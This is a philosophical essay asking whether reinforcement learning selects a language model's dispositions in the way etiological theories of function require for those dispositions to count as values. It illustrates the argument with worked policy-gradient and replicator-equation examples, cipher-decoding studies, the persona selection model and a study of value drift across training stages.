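Heylighen accepts that reinforcement learning is a form of selection. If training does not select anything, no network has a history of selection, and the etiological criterion implies that no network has values. But training looks very little like evolution. In natural selection, many variants exist side by side, and some leave more offspring than others. In training there is usually one network, and the standard procedure, gradient descent, adjusts its weights slightly in whatever direction improves the result. No variant is eliminated, and the improved network is not chosen from existing variants, because it did not exist before the adjustment.

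Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer part of this objection. They note that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower error, but argue that the difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics because both processes optimise something, and so both create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They are right that variation need not be random. If zebras' mutations had tended to produce stripes, stripes that spread by deterring flies would still be for deterring flies. But optimisation alone is not enough for a goal. A ball rolling into a valley keeps moving to lower ground, and nobody thinks it has failed if it gets stuck behind a rock. Their reply also does not address the other half of the objection, that a single network is not a population.

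### Competition inside one network

Garson's wider theory, on which a trait can get a function by outlasting its rivals, requires a population but not offspring. He has revised his definition of a population in response to counterexamples involving rocks. At first he required only that the members affect one another's chances of lasting. Neander then imagined a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves, so that the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson added that each member must affect many others, and Peter Schulte replied with a rockfall, in which all the rocks smash into each other on the way down. In his 2024 version, Garson requires that the members be of the same type and use some common resource, so that each one's use of it helps or hinders the others' use. This condition includes two mice running for one food pellet but excludes the rocks.

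Garson's main example of such competition, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), is a set of experiments from the 1960s on kittens with one eye covered from birth. Over the next few months, most of the neurons in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because in kittens with both eyes covered, the neurons went on responding to both. The connections from the open eye had driven out the others. Garson concludes that the surviving connections acquired the function of carrying visual information, since that activity explains why they survived. He contrasts this with Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. He says that if a connection grows stronger without any competing connection losing out, nothing has been selected and no new function is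 created.

The weights of a network fit this theory badly, because one weight can grow without taking anything away from another. The network's possible outputs fit better. Each answer has only one ending, so an ending that tells someone to see a doctor takes the place of one that tells them to rest at home. The probabilities of the possible endings add up to 1, so one can become more likely only if others become less likely. If training is selection in Garson's sense, it selects among a network's dispositions to give different outputs, much as a father's attention selects among an infant's cries.

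This condition is easy to meet, since the possible next tokens also compete for probability during pretraining, when the network only learns to match existing text. Garson's definition also requires that some activity of the disposition caused it to be retained, so one has to ask why the winning output won.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains that Nicholas Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped, in the system's history, to create or reinforce the disposition that now produces it. Natural selection can create or reinforce a disposition in this way, but so can learning from feedback within one lifetime, so Shea's account doesn't require a population. For example, a frog snaps at small, dark, flying things, and the habit persisted because these things were usually nutritious.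 So the frog fails if it catches a small, dark thing that is not food.

Shea's approach, which Butlin borrows, avoids the problem with rocks by listing the processes that count. A critic could call the list arbitrary. The approach's practical advantage for neural networks is that one can examine a training method to see whether the consequences of the network's outputs affected what it learned.

### A choice among three outputs

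Suppose a model has three ways to end an answer about a headache. It says "rest at home" with probability 0.5, "see a doctor" with probability 0.3 and "drink water" with probability 0.2. Only "see a doctor" earns a reward, which is 1.

The network computes a score for each ending and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This is the softmax function. If we raise the score of ending *a* by a tiny amount ε, its probability π(a) rises by ε × π(a) × (1 − π(a)), and the probability of every other ending *b* falls by ε × π(a) × π(b). To find the effect on the average reward, we multiply each of these changes by the reward for that ending and add them up. The result is

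ε × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the reward for ending *a* and r̄ is the average reward, here 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods most often used on language models, change each score in proportion to π(a)(r(a) − r̄). For "see a doctor" this is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. The derivation in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same formula for games in which the reward also depends on what another player does.

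If the network is instead in pretraining, and the next words in the text are "see a doctor", next-token training raises the score of those words in proportion to 1 − p, where p is their probability, and lowers the score of each alternative in proportion to that alternative's probability.

| | Rest at home | See a doctor | Drink water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
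| Change in score, policy gradient | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Change in score, next-token training | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

Each policy-gradient change is exactly 0.3 times the next-token change, so the two methods push the network in the same direction. The 0.3 is the probability that the model says "see a doctor" and gets the reward. If the model never said it, the policy gradient would be zero, however large the reward. Next-token training would push hardest in that case, because it does not need the model to produce the output.

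If raters began to reward "rest at home" instead, the policy gradient would strengthen that ending, but next-token training would keep strengthening "see a doctor" for as long as the text said so. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs according to what follows from them, while next-token training strengthens whatever output matches a text that already exists.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if a model's task is to state the capital, but a success if its task is to produce the likeliest continuation. Williams argues that pretraining gives a model only the task of producing likely continuations, because false continuations count against it only when they are improbable. Human raters, by contrast, can mark an answer down because it is false, and so give the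 model a task that involves getting the facts right.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists have an equation of their own for how selection changes a population. If a type makes up a share w of the population, its share changes at the rate

w × (fitness of the type − average fitness)

This is known as the replicator equation, and it has the same form as the policy-gradient formula, with shares in place of probabilities and fitness in place of reward. One learner can naturally be treated as a population. For example, a model that outputs "rest at home" half the time corresponds to a population in which half the members do so.

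However, the replicator equation gives the change in the shares themselves, while the policy gradient gives the change in the scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. In our example, the probabilities would begin to change at rates of −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06 under the replicator equation, and at about −0.063, +0.070 and −0.007 under the plain policy gradient.

A variant called the natural policy gradient removes the difference. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than by how much the scores do. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows in a short derivation that each score then rises at a rate equal to the reward for its output. The probabilities therefore follow the replicator equation exactly, and the plain policy gradient is a "warped" version of it. *Neural Replicator Dynamics*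 (2019) contains a similar result for learning in separate steps, provided that every situation has its own list of scores. A real network breaks this condition because it uses the same weights in all situations.

Because of this warping, the final frequencies of a model's outputs can mislead about what training selected for. "Rest at home" and "drink water" both earn no reward, so under the replicator equation they shrink at the same proportional rate, and the first stays two and a half times as common as the second. Under the plain policy gradient, "rest at home" initially shrinks more than three times as fast as "drink water" in proportion to its size. The policy gradient can also widen the gap between outputs that earn the same reward. Suppose the model says "rest at home" with probability 0.6, "see a doctor" with 0.3 and "ask a pharmacist" with 0.1, and the last two both earn a reward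 of 1. Their scores start to rise by 0.18 and 0.06, so the lead of "see a doctor" grows, although raters liked the two answers equally. That lead came from pretraining and the update rule enlarged it, so the final frequencies would not show that training had selected for doctors over pharmacists.

A rare output that is rewarded also becomes common more slowly than a rare beneficial mutation. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a thousand and earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Its probability initially grows at nearly 100 per cent per unit of time under the replicator equation, but at about 0.2 per cent under the plain policy gradient.

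I don't think the criterion needs training to match the replicator equation exactly. Real populations also depart from it, through chance and new mutations, and hearts still have functions. What matters for a selected effect is that the reward made the rewarded output more common than it would otherwise have been, which is also true under the plain policy gradient. The exact match mainly answers the worry that training changes a single network rather than a population. At the level of outputs, one network under the natural policy gradient changes just as an idealised population would under selection, even though gradient descent computes the change and no individuals die.

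### Imitating one's own successes

Suppose that instead of using a policy-gradient method, developers ask the model about the headache ten times, keep only the answers that earned a reward, and run ordinary next-token training on those. On average, three of the ten answers will be "see a doctor". Training on each one changes the scores by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, so together they contribute −1.5, +2.1 and −0.6. Dividing by the ten attempts gives −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06, which is exactly the policy gradient. Dividing by the three kept answers instead gives a larger step in the same direction.

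The equality holds only for the first update. After that, a policy-gradient method samples new answers from the changed model, while the developers may keep training on the three old answers. In the pharmacist example, a large set of kept answers would mention doctors three times as often as pharmacists. Training on that fixed set until the model stops improving would give it probabilities of 0.75 for doctors and 0.25 for pharmacists. The replicator equation gives the same probabilities because it preserves the ratio between equally fit types, which the plain policy gradient does not. In this example, what engineers call supervised learning is therefore closer to evolution than what they call reinforcement learning.

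This is a problem for any version of the criterion that classifies training by the name of the method. Butlin excludes a network that learned to copy a reinforcement learner because the value of an action explains the copy's behaviour only through its role in producing the training data. One could say the same of the model that imitates its own rewarded answers, but that model produced the data itself, and the reward determined which of its answers it was trained on. It seems arbitrary to count only the final step as the learning process and leave out the sampling and filtering. If we include them, the whole process responds to the consequences of the model's outputs, and the criterion should classify it the same way as policy-gradient training.

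It is less clear whether training is selection when the answers come from a different network. Developers often run many copies of a model on separate machines and combine their outputs, and nobody would say that each copy is merely mimicking the others. If the answers come from last month's version of the model, or from a larger model by the same company, the update is calculated the same way, but the outputs that earned the reward are less and less the learner's own. Garson notes that an animal can learn by imitating another's behaviour without anything like selection taking place. A network that copies an unrelated network's successful answers is in the same position, and I see no sharp line between an earlier version of a network and an unrelated one.

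### Which methods teach a network to act for later effects

Butlin's instrumental view requires more than selection for an effect, since the learning must also be sensitive to instrumental value. Current training methods differ in whether they meet this condition, and sometimes whether a method meets it depends on how developers apply it.

Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by other people fails Butlin's test, because the procedure feeds the network the example's next token regardless of what the network would have output. If the examples are the network's own rewarded answers, the result depends on whether the network took several steps to produce them.

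Preference optimization starts from pairs of answers, with a record of which one a rater preferred. The most common version, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate network to calculate rewards. If the rater preferred "see a doctor" to "rest at home", the first update raises the score of "see a doctor", lowers the score of "rest at home" by the same amount, and leaves the third score unchanged. This equals the next-token update towards the preferred answer minus the next-token update towards the rejected one.

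Suppose that the model wrote both answers in each pair, and that the developers keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer would have earned a reward. In our example, 30 per cent of the original pairs compare "see a doctor" with "rest at home", and 12 per cent compare it with "drink water". The average change is proportional to −0.30 for "rest at home", +0.42 for "see a doctor" and −0.12 for "drink water", which is twice the policy gradient. Preference optimization on a model's own answers can therefore begin in the same direction as reinforcement learning. If other models wrote the pairs, the raters were judging those models' answers, and the method is closer to imitation, though it does at least teach the network which answers to avoid.

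For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the verdict depends, as with InstructGPT, on whether we count each token or the whole answer as an output. Butlin's remarks on translation programs suggest counting whole answers. Some of these programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, and he denies that this is agency because the output is the sentence, and the program does not choose it for its effect on later inputs. But these programs were also never trained in a way that gave one word credit for making a better ending possible. A model rewarded for its finished answers is trained in this way. It might learn to begin with a question about symptoms because answers that begin this way end better. That looks like real sensitivity to instrumental value, but it extends only to the end of the answer unless the training covers whole conversations.

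The training of agents on long tasks, which became common in 2025 and 2026, passes the test most clearly. The model issues a command, a computer carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This may go on for hundreds of steps before the model receives a reward, for example for getting a piece of software to work. Suppose a model that is repairing a program can either run the tests first, which it does 20 per cent of the time, or start editing at once. Running the tests earns no reward itself, but it produces an error message, and a model that has read the message succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 40. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The policy-gradient formula, applied to the first step, gives a change in score of 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.08 for running the tests and −0.08 for editing at once. Training makes the model more likely to run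 the tests because of the information they return.

On Butlin's view, a second model that learned to run the tests from transcripts of the first model's repairs would be only a copy, though the two might be impossible to tell apart in use. Companies train models on transcripts from other models, often before reinforcement learning, so it may be hard to know how much of a released model's habit came from the transcripts and how much from reinforcement learning.

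### Weights that change without having helped

Butlin describes neural network training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones. This is roughly true of next-token training, where the changes get smaller as the predictions improve. It is misleading about the simplest form of the policy gradient, which leaves the weights unchanged when an answer earns zero reward and changes them to make the answer more likely when it earns a positive reward. This method therefore modifies weights after success, and it can modify weights that had nothing to do with that success.

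Suppose a model's score for the answer "see a doctor" is the sum of two weights. The first is 1 and counts whenever a question mentions a symptom. The second is 0 and counts whenever the text contains a question mark. Somebody asks, "Why does my head hurt?", the model tells them to see a doctor, and the answer earns a reward. The second weight was zero, so it contributed nothing to the score. But raising it would also have made the answer more likely, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, say 0.2. If somebody now asks a question about their taxes, the score for "see a doctor" is 0.2 instead of zero. The model has become slightly more likely to answer a tax question by recommending a doctor, though it has never earned a reward for doing so.

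On Garson's theory, the second weight has no function yet, because it has only just taken its new value and has not outlasted anything. It could acquire one if it went on to help produce rewarded answers and training kept it in place for that reason. On Millikan's theory, if the training procedure has the job of producing networks that earn reward, the new value has the derived function of helping to earn it, even before it has had any effect. Neither theory gives the weight the function of recommending doctors to taxpayers. Training will probably weaken the tendency to give this advice if it includes tax questions on which the advice scores badly. Otherwise, the tendency may stay in the finished model as a by-product of training on headaches.

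Chance also changes a network's weights. Suppose half of the model's answers begin with "Certainly" and half with "Sure", and raters don't care which. The formula gives an expected change of zero for both words, since they earn the same average reward. But a batch of ten rewarded answers may contain seven that begin with "Certainly", and the simplest policy-gradient method will then make that word more likely. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many large batches, but may not if the batches are few or small. Biologists call this drift when it happens to genes. Reinforcement learning has changed how often the model says "Certainly", but the word does not have the function of pleasing raters, because it never pleased them more than "Sure" did.

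Some changes do not depend on the outputs. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless training pushes it back up. Human-feedback training also usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which preserves some old tendencies whether or not they help to earn reward. A change in a weight or tendency during reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that training selected that weight or tendency for anything. To show that it was selected, one has to find out whether the reward would have been lower without it.

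## Can a disposition that comes from pretraining be a value?

A language model learns many tendencies from text before developers first reward it for anything. Some are plainly statistical artifacts. The clearest cases come from puzzles with only one right answer, where the answer's frequency in ordinary writing should not matter.

### Ciphers and common sentences

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Anyone who knows the shift can decode a message letter by letter, however improbable the message is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on such ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*. It decoded 51 per cent of them correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when the answer was improbable. It also reversed lists of words correctly 97 per cent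 of the time when the result was a probable sentence, but 53 per cent of the time when it was not.

Performance also depended on how common the task was. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same message encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

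For example, suppose the network's rough decoding of the letters favours the correct sentence over a more familiar one by 20 to 1, but the familiar sentence is 100 times more common in text. If the network combines these odds with the sentences' frequencies, the result is 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, in favour of the wrong sentence. This is a sensible way to predict ordinary text, because a garbled sentence is usually a corrupted copy of the common sentence it resembles. It is a problem only when the task is to decode the exact text.

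McCoy and colleagues call their method the "teleological approach" because they predict what a system will do from the problem it developed to solve. They compare GPT-4's errors to human back pain, which biologists partly trace to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. The comparison suggests that GPT-4's tendency to produce common sentences has some purpose. The tendency lowered the error in pretraining, so on Garson's theory it may well have the function of helping to match text. But pretraining did not depend on how common sentences affect readers, so we have no reason to think that GPT-4 valued such sentences.

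Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, and a reward for correct answers should count against this pull. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It decoded 47 per cent of the ciphers with the least probable answers and 92 per cent of those with the most probable. Older models had done much worse on rare versions of common tasks than on the common versions, but o1-preview nearly closed this gap. It scored 99.9 per cent when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100 per cent when using the first letter, though it used far more tokens of working on the second-letter acronyms. The gap in accuracy returned when the researchers made a task harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the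 model was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and o1, so these scores are out of date, but the pattern still appears in work on somewhat later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model first works out instructions for a task. The method helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions remind the model what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already carry out the steps, but the unfamiliar shift led them to make mistakes.

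OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. But if o1 was rewarded for correct decoding, its bias towards common sentences lowered its reward, so reward cannot explain why the bias remained. When a tendency survives later training that worked against it, that is strong evidence that it is left over from pretraining. Most tendencies are harder to classify because later training did not penalize them.

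### Can matching text give a network a purpose?

Butlin argues that no base model is an agent, however capable, because its outputs had no effect on its later inputs during pretraining. He thinks the way people use base models obscures this. When a base model continues a prompt for several hundred words, each word becomes part of the next input, so it would be useful to choose words for what they make possible later. But the model was never trained to do this. It may have learned to consider which words could follow a candidate word, but if it does this only to predict the next word better, Butlin still denies that it is acting.

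He allows that pretraining may be relevant to goals. A model that is good at predicting how people reply can predict how its own outputs would change a conversation. If it could also evaluate the possible resulting conversations and choose its outputs accordingly, it would be acting for later effects. So pretraining could teach a model to predict consequences, but the standard for judging them would have to come from something else.

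Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a language model's internal states can be about things in the world, or only about words. They explicitly say they are not claiming that models have minds. But if a value has to be a value of something, it matters how a network's states could come to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the network's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that this may serve, such as describing the world accurately.

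Coelho Mollo and Millière's original paper relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. As in Williams's argument, raters who mark down false answers give the model the function of producing true ones. Grindrod objected that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to decide whether a model's words have meaning, since base models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a model is impressive and whether its words have meaning are separate questions, because a simple animal can have meaningful internal states and an impressive machine can lack them. This seems right, and similarly, a short period of reinforcement might make a tendency a value without making the model noticeably more capable.

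The original paper only speculated that pretraining might be enough in some domains. A 2025 revision develops this into an argument. Its best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The network had no built-in knowledge of the board or the rules, yet it appears to have developed an internal representation of the state of the board, which it uses to predict legal moves. Keeping track of the board is the most efficient way to predict the next move, so training favoured weights that did this. The revision concludes that the network acquired the ultimate function of predicting legal moves.

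Williams's argument about Warsaw and Kraków suggests a difficulty. Suppose many of the records had come from a faulty program that allowed an illegal move in one position. Pretraining would have taught Othello-GPT to expect that move there. It is therefore unclear whether the network's function is to follow the rules of Othello or to follow whatever process produced the records. When the records are accurate, both functions give the same predictions, so we can't tell from this example which one the network has.

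Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a more general objection. (The journal's issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to the 2025 revision and cites a preprint from 2026.) He accepts that training is selection but asks what it tests a model's internal states against. A frog whose detector missed flies went hungry, so the detector was tested by the same world it was about. A language model's internal states pass if they lead to suitable text. For example, settlers on Mars would soon stop using "outside" to mean somewhere pleasant, but a model they had brought from Earth would go on advising them to step out for fresh air until it was trained on new text.

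Cojocariu thinks human feedback has the same problem. A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the network receives a number that grades the text. The model's contact with the world is only indirect, through the rater.

Cojocariu's objection is stronger against pretraining than against reinforcement learning. A selected-effects theory does not require the standard to come from the animal itself. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding because they wanted their sheep herded, and herding is still what the dogs' tendencies are for. Cojocariu could answer that a sheepdog at least interacts with sheep, whereas a language model interacts only with text. But a model that learns to repair software by issuing commands and reading the results does interact with the software. Its reward can depend on whether the program runs, which is hard to describe as selection for suitable language.

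Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about Othello-GPT, they have not shown that it values anything. They point out that statements and goals have different "directions of fit". A statement is supposed to match the world, whereas a goal is satisfied when the world changes to match it. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is like a statement. Its training compared its predictions with the records and took no account of who won, so nothing in its history makes winning count as success. A network trained on champions' games might often win, but on Butlin's view it would only be mimicking players who were trying to win.

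### Characters learned from text

The text used in pretraining is full of people who want things, and a network that predicts their words well must in some way keep track of what they want. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), language models learn in pretraining to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A person who talks to the finished model is talking to something roughly like a character in a story that the network is writing. *Persona selection model*, a shorter account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default. Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

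If this is right, an assistant's values mostly began as the values of characters in text. On the etiological criterion, whether they are also the assistant's values depends on how training picked out the character. A user who asks a model to talk like a pirate also picks out a character, but the request leaves the weights unchanged and does not select the pirate's greed for any effect. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights, but it favours whichever character's lines resemble the example answers. Reinforcement favours characters because of how people respond to what they say or how it scores on tests.

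Suppose a base model answers questions about headaches as one of three characters, and raters reward only the advice to see a doctor. Suppose also that each round of training changes a character's share of the answers in proportion to how often it earns the reward, as in the replicator equation.

| | Cautious nurse | Know-all on a forum | Seller of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share after pretraining | 20% | 50% | 30% |
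| Chance of advising a doctor | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Share after one round | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Share after two rounds | 84% | 10% | 6% |

This is the kind of selection the criterion requires, because the nurse becomes dominant through the effects of what the nurse says. But the raters rewarded only the nurse's advice. Suppose the nurse also distrusts herbal remedies and the other two characters do not. This distrust would also spread from 20 to 84 per cent of the model's answers, although no rater saw an answer about herbs. In Sober's terms, there was selection for the advice but only selection of the distrust.

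The persona model therefore creates a problem for the criterion. The distrust and the advice belong to the same character, and they might be equally stable and have equal influence on what the model does. Someone who thinks an assistant's values are those of its character would count both as values. The criterion counts only the advice, which can look arbitrary.

A defender could reply that a real nurse may have learned to distrust herbal remedies because some of her patients came to harm, so her distrust serves a purpose, while the model picked up the nurse's way of talking without that history. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept that history matters.

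The calculation assumes that a network stores its characters as separate units that training can strengthen or weaken, which may not be true. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and whether there might be sources of agency outside it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* compared it with *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In the story, reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining, and it distorts the existing persona instead of switching to a different one. If this happens, some of the assistant's traits will not have come from any character in the pretraining text.

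Marks and colleagues also recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data, presumably so that the Assistant will take after them. This would only help if pretraining text affects how the model behaves much later. Suppose a model behaves honestly because it read many stories about honest machines. No reward would have selected the honesty, but the developers would have chosen the stories to produce it. On Millikan's theory, the honesty could get a derived function from the developers' purpose, much as a tool does, but on Butlin's theory it would not be a goal of the model.

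### Left over, kept, created or carried along

A tendency in a finished model can have at least four histories, and people who know the model only from its transcripts may be unable to tell which one it has.

| History | Example | Why the finished model has the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Left over from pretraining | A pull towards common sentences when decoding ciphers | The sentences were common in the text |
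| Begun in pretraining and kept by reinforcement | Advice to see a doctor, which raters then reward | Web pages gave the advice, and rewards maintained it |
| Created by reinforcement | Skilled use of a program that came out after pretraining | Using the program earned reward |
| A by-product of reinforcement | Longer answers, where raters cared only about the advice | Something that came with it earned reward |

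The third history is partly a matter of degree, because reinforcement can strengthen only what a network already does at least occasionally. A model that has never read about a new program may still try a few plausible commands, and if one works, training can make the model use it more often. After many such steps, the model may use the program in a way that it would almost never have tried at the start. It is reasonable to call this a new tendency, although each step began with something the model already did.

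The criterion is least clear about tendencies that began in pretraining and were kept in later training. Refusing requests may often have this history, since people on the web often decline to do things, and a base model could easily learn this before anyone rewards it. If a tendency's origin determines whether it is a value, then refusal is a statistical artifact that later rewards only made more frequent.

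Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" theory, which ties functions to recent selection, gives a better answer. If the model still refuses because raters rewarded it for refusing, then refusing now has a function, and the web pages no longer matter. The function could change again if an automatic check that penalised certain answers later replaced the raters.

But in a network, a tendency can last without anything maintaining it. In living things, mutations keep damaging genes, so if a complicated organ has lasted for thousands of generations, selection has almost certainly been removing the damaged versions. A network's weights stay the same until something changes them. Weight decay and training on other tasks do disturb them, but many tendencies may survive because nothing disturbed them enough. Such a tendency is left over from pretraining, even if the model later went through a long period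 of reinforcement.

Reinforcement has kept a tendency only if reward made some difference to it. Suppose a base model advises 30 per cent of people with headaches to see a doctor, training on computer code accidentally reduces this to 20 per cent, and rewards on medical questions then bring it back to 30. The rewards explain why the final figure is 30 and not 20, but comparing the base model with the finished one would miss this because it would show no change.

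Under this requirement, a tendency can fail to be a value because pretraining has already made it perfectly consistent, which seems strange. Suppose one base model always advises people to see a doctor, another does so 99 per cent of the time, and both are then trained with raters who reward only that advice. The first model's answers all earn the same reward, so the policy gradient is zero and the tendency is never reinforced. The second model sometimes omits the advice and earns less, so training reinforces the tendency until the model gives the advice every time. The two finished models might behave identically, yet the tendency would be a value only in the second.

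A defender of the criterion could say that rewards would have restored the first model's tendency if it had ever weakened. That is true, but a theory that counts what would have happened no longer relies only on actual history. The defender could instead accept the strange result, perhaps adding that pretraining rarely makes any tendency perfect.

### When models acquire their stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured when models' opinions changed during the stages of training that follow pretraining. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 3 and 8 billion weights. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of eleven topics. The model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was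 to be supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92 per cent agreement.

The researchers call a model's average stance on a topic its value. This is a weaker notion of value than a disposition that makes some outcome count as success. By their definition, a base model that copied its opinions from newspapers would have values.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they trained the same base models on example answers from either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of artificially generated tasks. Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-weight Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability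 of a supportive answer by 0.15. The difference is probably because the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to refuse or to stay neutral. OpenAI may have reinforced that neutrality in GPT-3.5, but the smaller model only imitated it, so on Butlin's view this would not give the smaller model the same goal.

The researchers then trained the models on UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of preferred and rejected answers. They compared PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a separate network that calculates the reward, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and a simplified variant called SimPO. The probability of a neutral answer changed as follows.

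| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and conclude that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values. Calling the changes minimal somewhat understates them, since a fall of 0.24 is more than half as large as the most striking change the paper reports from fine-tuning, and larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration. The methods also moved answers about climate change in different directions, with PPO and SimPO making them more supportive and DPO making them more opposed.

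Still, the researchers' explanation for why the changes were not larger is convincing. The preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback usually took nearly the same stance, so the data gave little reason to favour one opinion over another. When the researchers used artificial answers whose stances clearly differed, preference training did change the models' opinions, in ways that depended on the method. The result therefore reflects the data that developers commonly use and doesn't show that reinforcement is weak.

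If the preferred and rejected answers did not differ in stance, training cannot have selected for any stance. The changes in stance may be by-products of selection for something else. For example, raters might have preferred fuller and more definite answers, and a definite answer is less likely to be neutral. This would explain why neutral answers became rarer under all three methods and on all three topics, although the side the answers took varied by method.

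The study does not show why the remaining opinions stayed the same. They may have been left over from fine-tuning, or rewards may have maintained them, and the measurements would look the same in both cases. PPO and DPO may also have limited how far the opinions could change, because PPO adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model and DPO also uses that model as a reference. SimPO does not. It reduced neutral answers the most on two of the three topics, as we would expect if the starting model had limited change under the other two methods, though the methods also differ in other ways.

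A penalty of this kind resembles the selection that removes harmful mutations, because it keeps a tendency in place by discouraging departures from it. But it applies to every departure, regardless of the consequences. If an opinion survived only because of the penalty, it was actively maintained, but not for its effects. It therefore has no function on the modern history theory, which requires that a trait's own effects explain why selection kept it.

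## Which outcome was a reinforced disposition selected for?

Even when rewards clearly strengthened a tendency because of its effects, applying the etiological criterion requires identifying which effect was responsible. A rewarded answer usually has several effects at once, and training history can determine what a system values only if it singles out one of them. Philosophers have debated this problem since the 1980s, mostly using the example of a frog snapping at a fly.

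### The frog's mistake

A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly it can eat. Jerry Fodor supposed, for simplicity, that all the small, dark, moving things where frogs evolved were flies. Snapping at flies then helped frogs just as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection seems to give us no reason to say that the frog's detector is for one rather than the other. But the choice determines what counts as an error. If the frog swallows a pellet that somebody flicks past it, its detector has made a mistake if it is for flies, but has worked correctly if it is for small, dark, moving things.

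According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of cannot settle what the frog's detector was selected for. The detector responded to small dark things, this got food into the frog, and the food kept the frog alive to breed. Each step caused the next, so none is a by-product. Neander gives the example of a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The blood takes up more oxygen, so the antelope can climb to higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture, stays healthier and leaves more offspring. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

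Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the detector's signal. The signal goes to the prey-catching system, whose job is to feed the frog. Whenever that system did its job in the past, there was food where the frog snapped, so the signal means that frog food is there, and a signal triggered by a pellet is mistaken. Critics object that this reasoning makes the signal's meaning implausibly specific. An infected fly does the frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is standing nearby, so the signal would seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow about".

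Neander looks instead at what the detector could respond to. Selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had, and no frog's eyes ever detected nutrients. So on this account, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, and the frog that swallows the pellet saw it correctly. Frogs can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain that handles visual signals, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

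Neander and Millikan disagree about what a single signal means, but their answers also suit different questions. Neander's is a good account of what triggers the snap, and Millikan's of what the snap is supposed to achieve. A value concerns an outcome, so Millikan's question seems more important here.

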